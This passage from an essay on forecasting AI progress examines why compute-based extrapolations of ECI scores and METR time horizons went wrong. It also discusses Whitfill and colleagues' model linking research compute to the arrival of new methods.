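A forecast based on compute can be wrong even if the relation between compute and scores is right, because developers may use more or less compute than expected. Suppose a forecaster in July 2024 started from Llama 3.1 405B, which has an ECI score of 129, and assumed that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9.2 points, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and that efficiency grows threefold a year. The forecast for November 2026 would be 153, with 13.8 points of the increase coming from training compute and 10.1 from efficiency.

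This forecast is 21 points too low, and it may also have overestimated compute, which would have offset part of a larger underestimate of everything else. It assumes about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, but most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26. If the best model also used only 10^26, compute should have added 3.9 points instead of 13.8. With the correct compute, the forecast would then have been 143, which is 31 points too low.

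The trend line from GPT-4 to June 2024, which starts from GPT-4's unusual lead, predicts a score of 130 for February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 that month without reasoning training, so the line was already too low for models of the older type. A wrong slope is easiest to recognise in a comparison like this one, where the training method stays the same.

New methods can make a forecast suddenly wrong, as Minerva did on MATH. They can also change the slope of a trend, which is harder to distinguish from an ordinary misjudgement of the rate. In the ECI example, the 6-point gap between GPT-4.5 and the reasoning line looks like a jump caused by reasoning training, but the 14 points that accumulated afterwards could have several causes.

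Saturation can make a forecast impossible to score. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite that Cotra's forecast referred to, so the suite could not have confirmed or refuted a figure of 24 hours. Results also become more sensitive to how researchers analyse them. When METR fixed a fitting mistake in March, recent horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Such a correction can turn a forecast that was slightly too low into one that was too high, with no change in the models. METR can replace the tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November, but then the forecast and the outcome refer to different tests.

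### Whether trends already include new methods

A long trend may be a better guide than these failures suggest, because its slope includes the gains from new methods. Before September 2024, developers had adopted step-by-step prompting, a better balance of parameters and text, training on human feedback and mixture-of-experts designs, all of which contributed to the earlier trend. If new methods keep arriving at a similar rate, a forecaster doesn't need to know what the next one will be. On this view, reasoning models were the next contribution to an old trend, and forecasters would have been right to leave room for something like them.

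Some of the record supports this. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, although the models at either end of that period, GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, share little beyond their basic design. Ho and colleagues' single line through both eras missed Claude Fable 5.2 by only 2 points more than the line through reasoning models alone did. The line for reasoning models stayed straight from 2024 to mid-2026, although growth in reinforcement learning compute probably slowed.

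But the argument explains why progress continues, not how fast it will be. A single method worth ten times the compute would have raised the frontier by about 9 ECI points, or a year and a half of progress at the non-reasoning rate. But two years after o1-mini, the frontier was still rising at more than twice that rate. Much of the slope of the line through both eras also comes from reasoning models. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024, believing it already included new methods, would still have been at least 18 points too low two years later.

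Large advances are rare, so a short record can give a misleading picture of how often they occur. Suppose methods worth 9 points each arrive at random, on average once every two years. A two-year record would contain none of them 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. Forecasters using it could easily conclude that new methods add nothing, or that they add 9 points a year, when the true average is 4.5. An eight-year record would contain none only 2% of the time. The non-reasoning line covers just under two years, which is too short to show the usual pace of new methods even if that pace is steady.

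### Compute as the source of new methods

Long-run extrapolation also needs a reason for new methods to keep arriving. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they come from experiments, which require compute. Their model starts with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, a larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

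γ × (growth rate of C + λ/β × growth rate of E)

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of all research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the formula becomes

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

This can predict the future only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant between about 2019 and 2025 because the horizon and compute each grew at a steady exponential rate over that period. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the horizon's growth rate, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which would require 8.6 years instead of 4.3.

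Whitfill and colleagues checked γ on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same methods. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon that remained after they fitted a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. Correcting for the balance between parameters and text raised this to 95%. Most of these horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the largest models gained somewhat less than the line implied. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

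The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. In this forecast, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

One of the two observations has not held since 2024. On METR's original tasks, the horizon had been doubling every 109 days since then, or growing about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In this model, research compute would have had to speed up equally, from a little over threefold a year to roughly tenfold. But Whitfill and colleagues' series for OpenAI follows a fairly straight line up to 2025, so something other than research compute must have raised the horizon. Their series leaves out inference compute, which the first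 reasoning models used heavily, and the steady-state formula does not allow for a single method that is worth far more than usual.

This failure does not refute the forecast of a delay. The model's predictions were too pessimistic for a period in which compute kept growing, but nobody has yet observed a sharp slowdown in the growth of total research compute. Anthropic's small training runs don't test the forecast either, because a company can limit the size of its largest run while using much more compute for experiments.

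The assumption that only compute limits the search for better methods is the most likely to fail next. It rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues extend the model so that researchers' work also contributes. The simple formula still holds if that work grows about as fast as compute. If it grows faster, progress depends less on compute, and METR's finding that AI research probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that this has begun. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. AI systems that do research need compute to run, so a slowdown in compute would still hold them back, but perhaps by less than the formula predicts.
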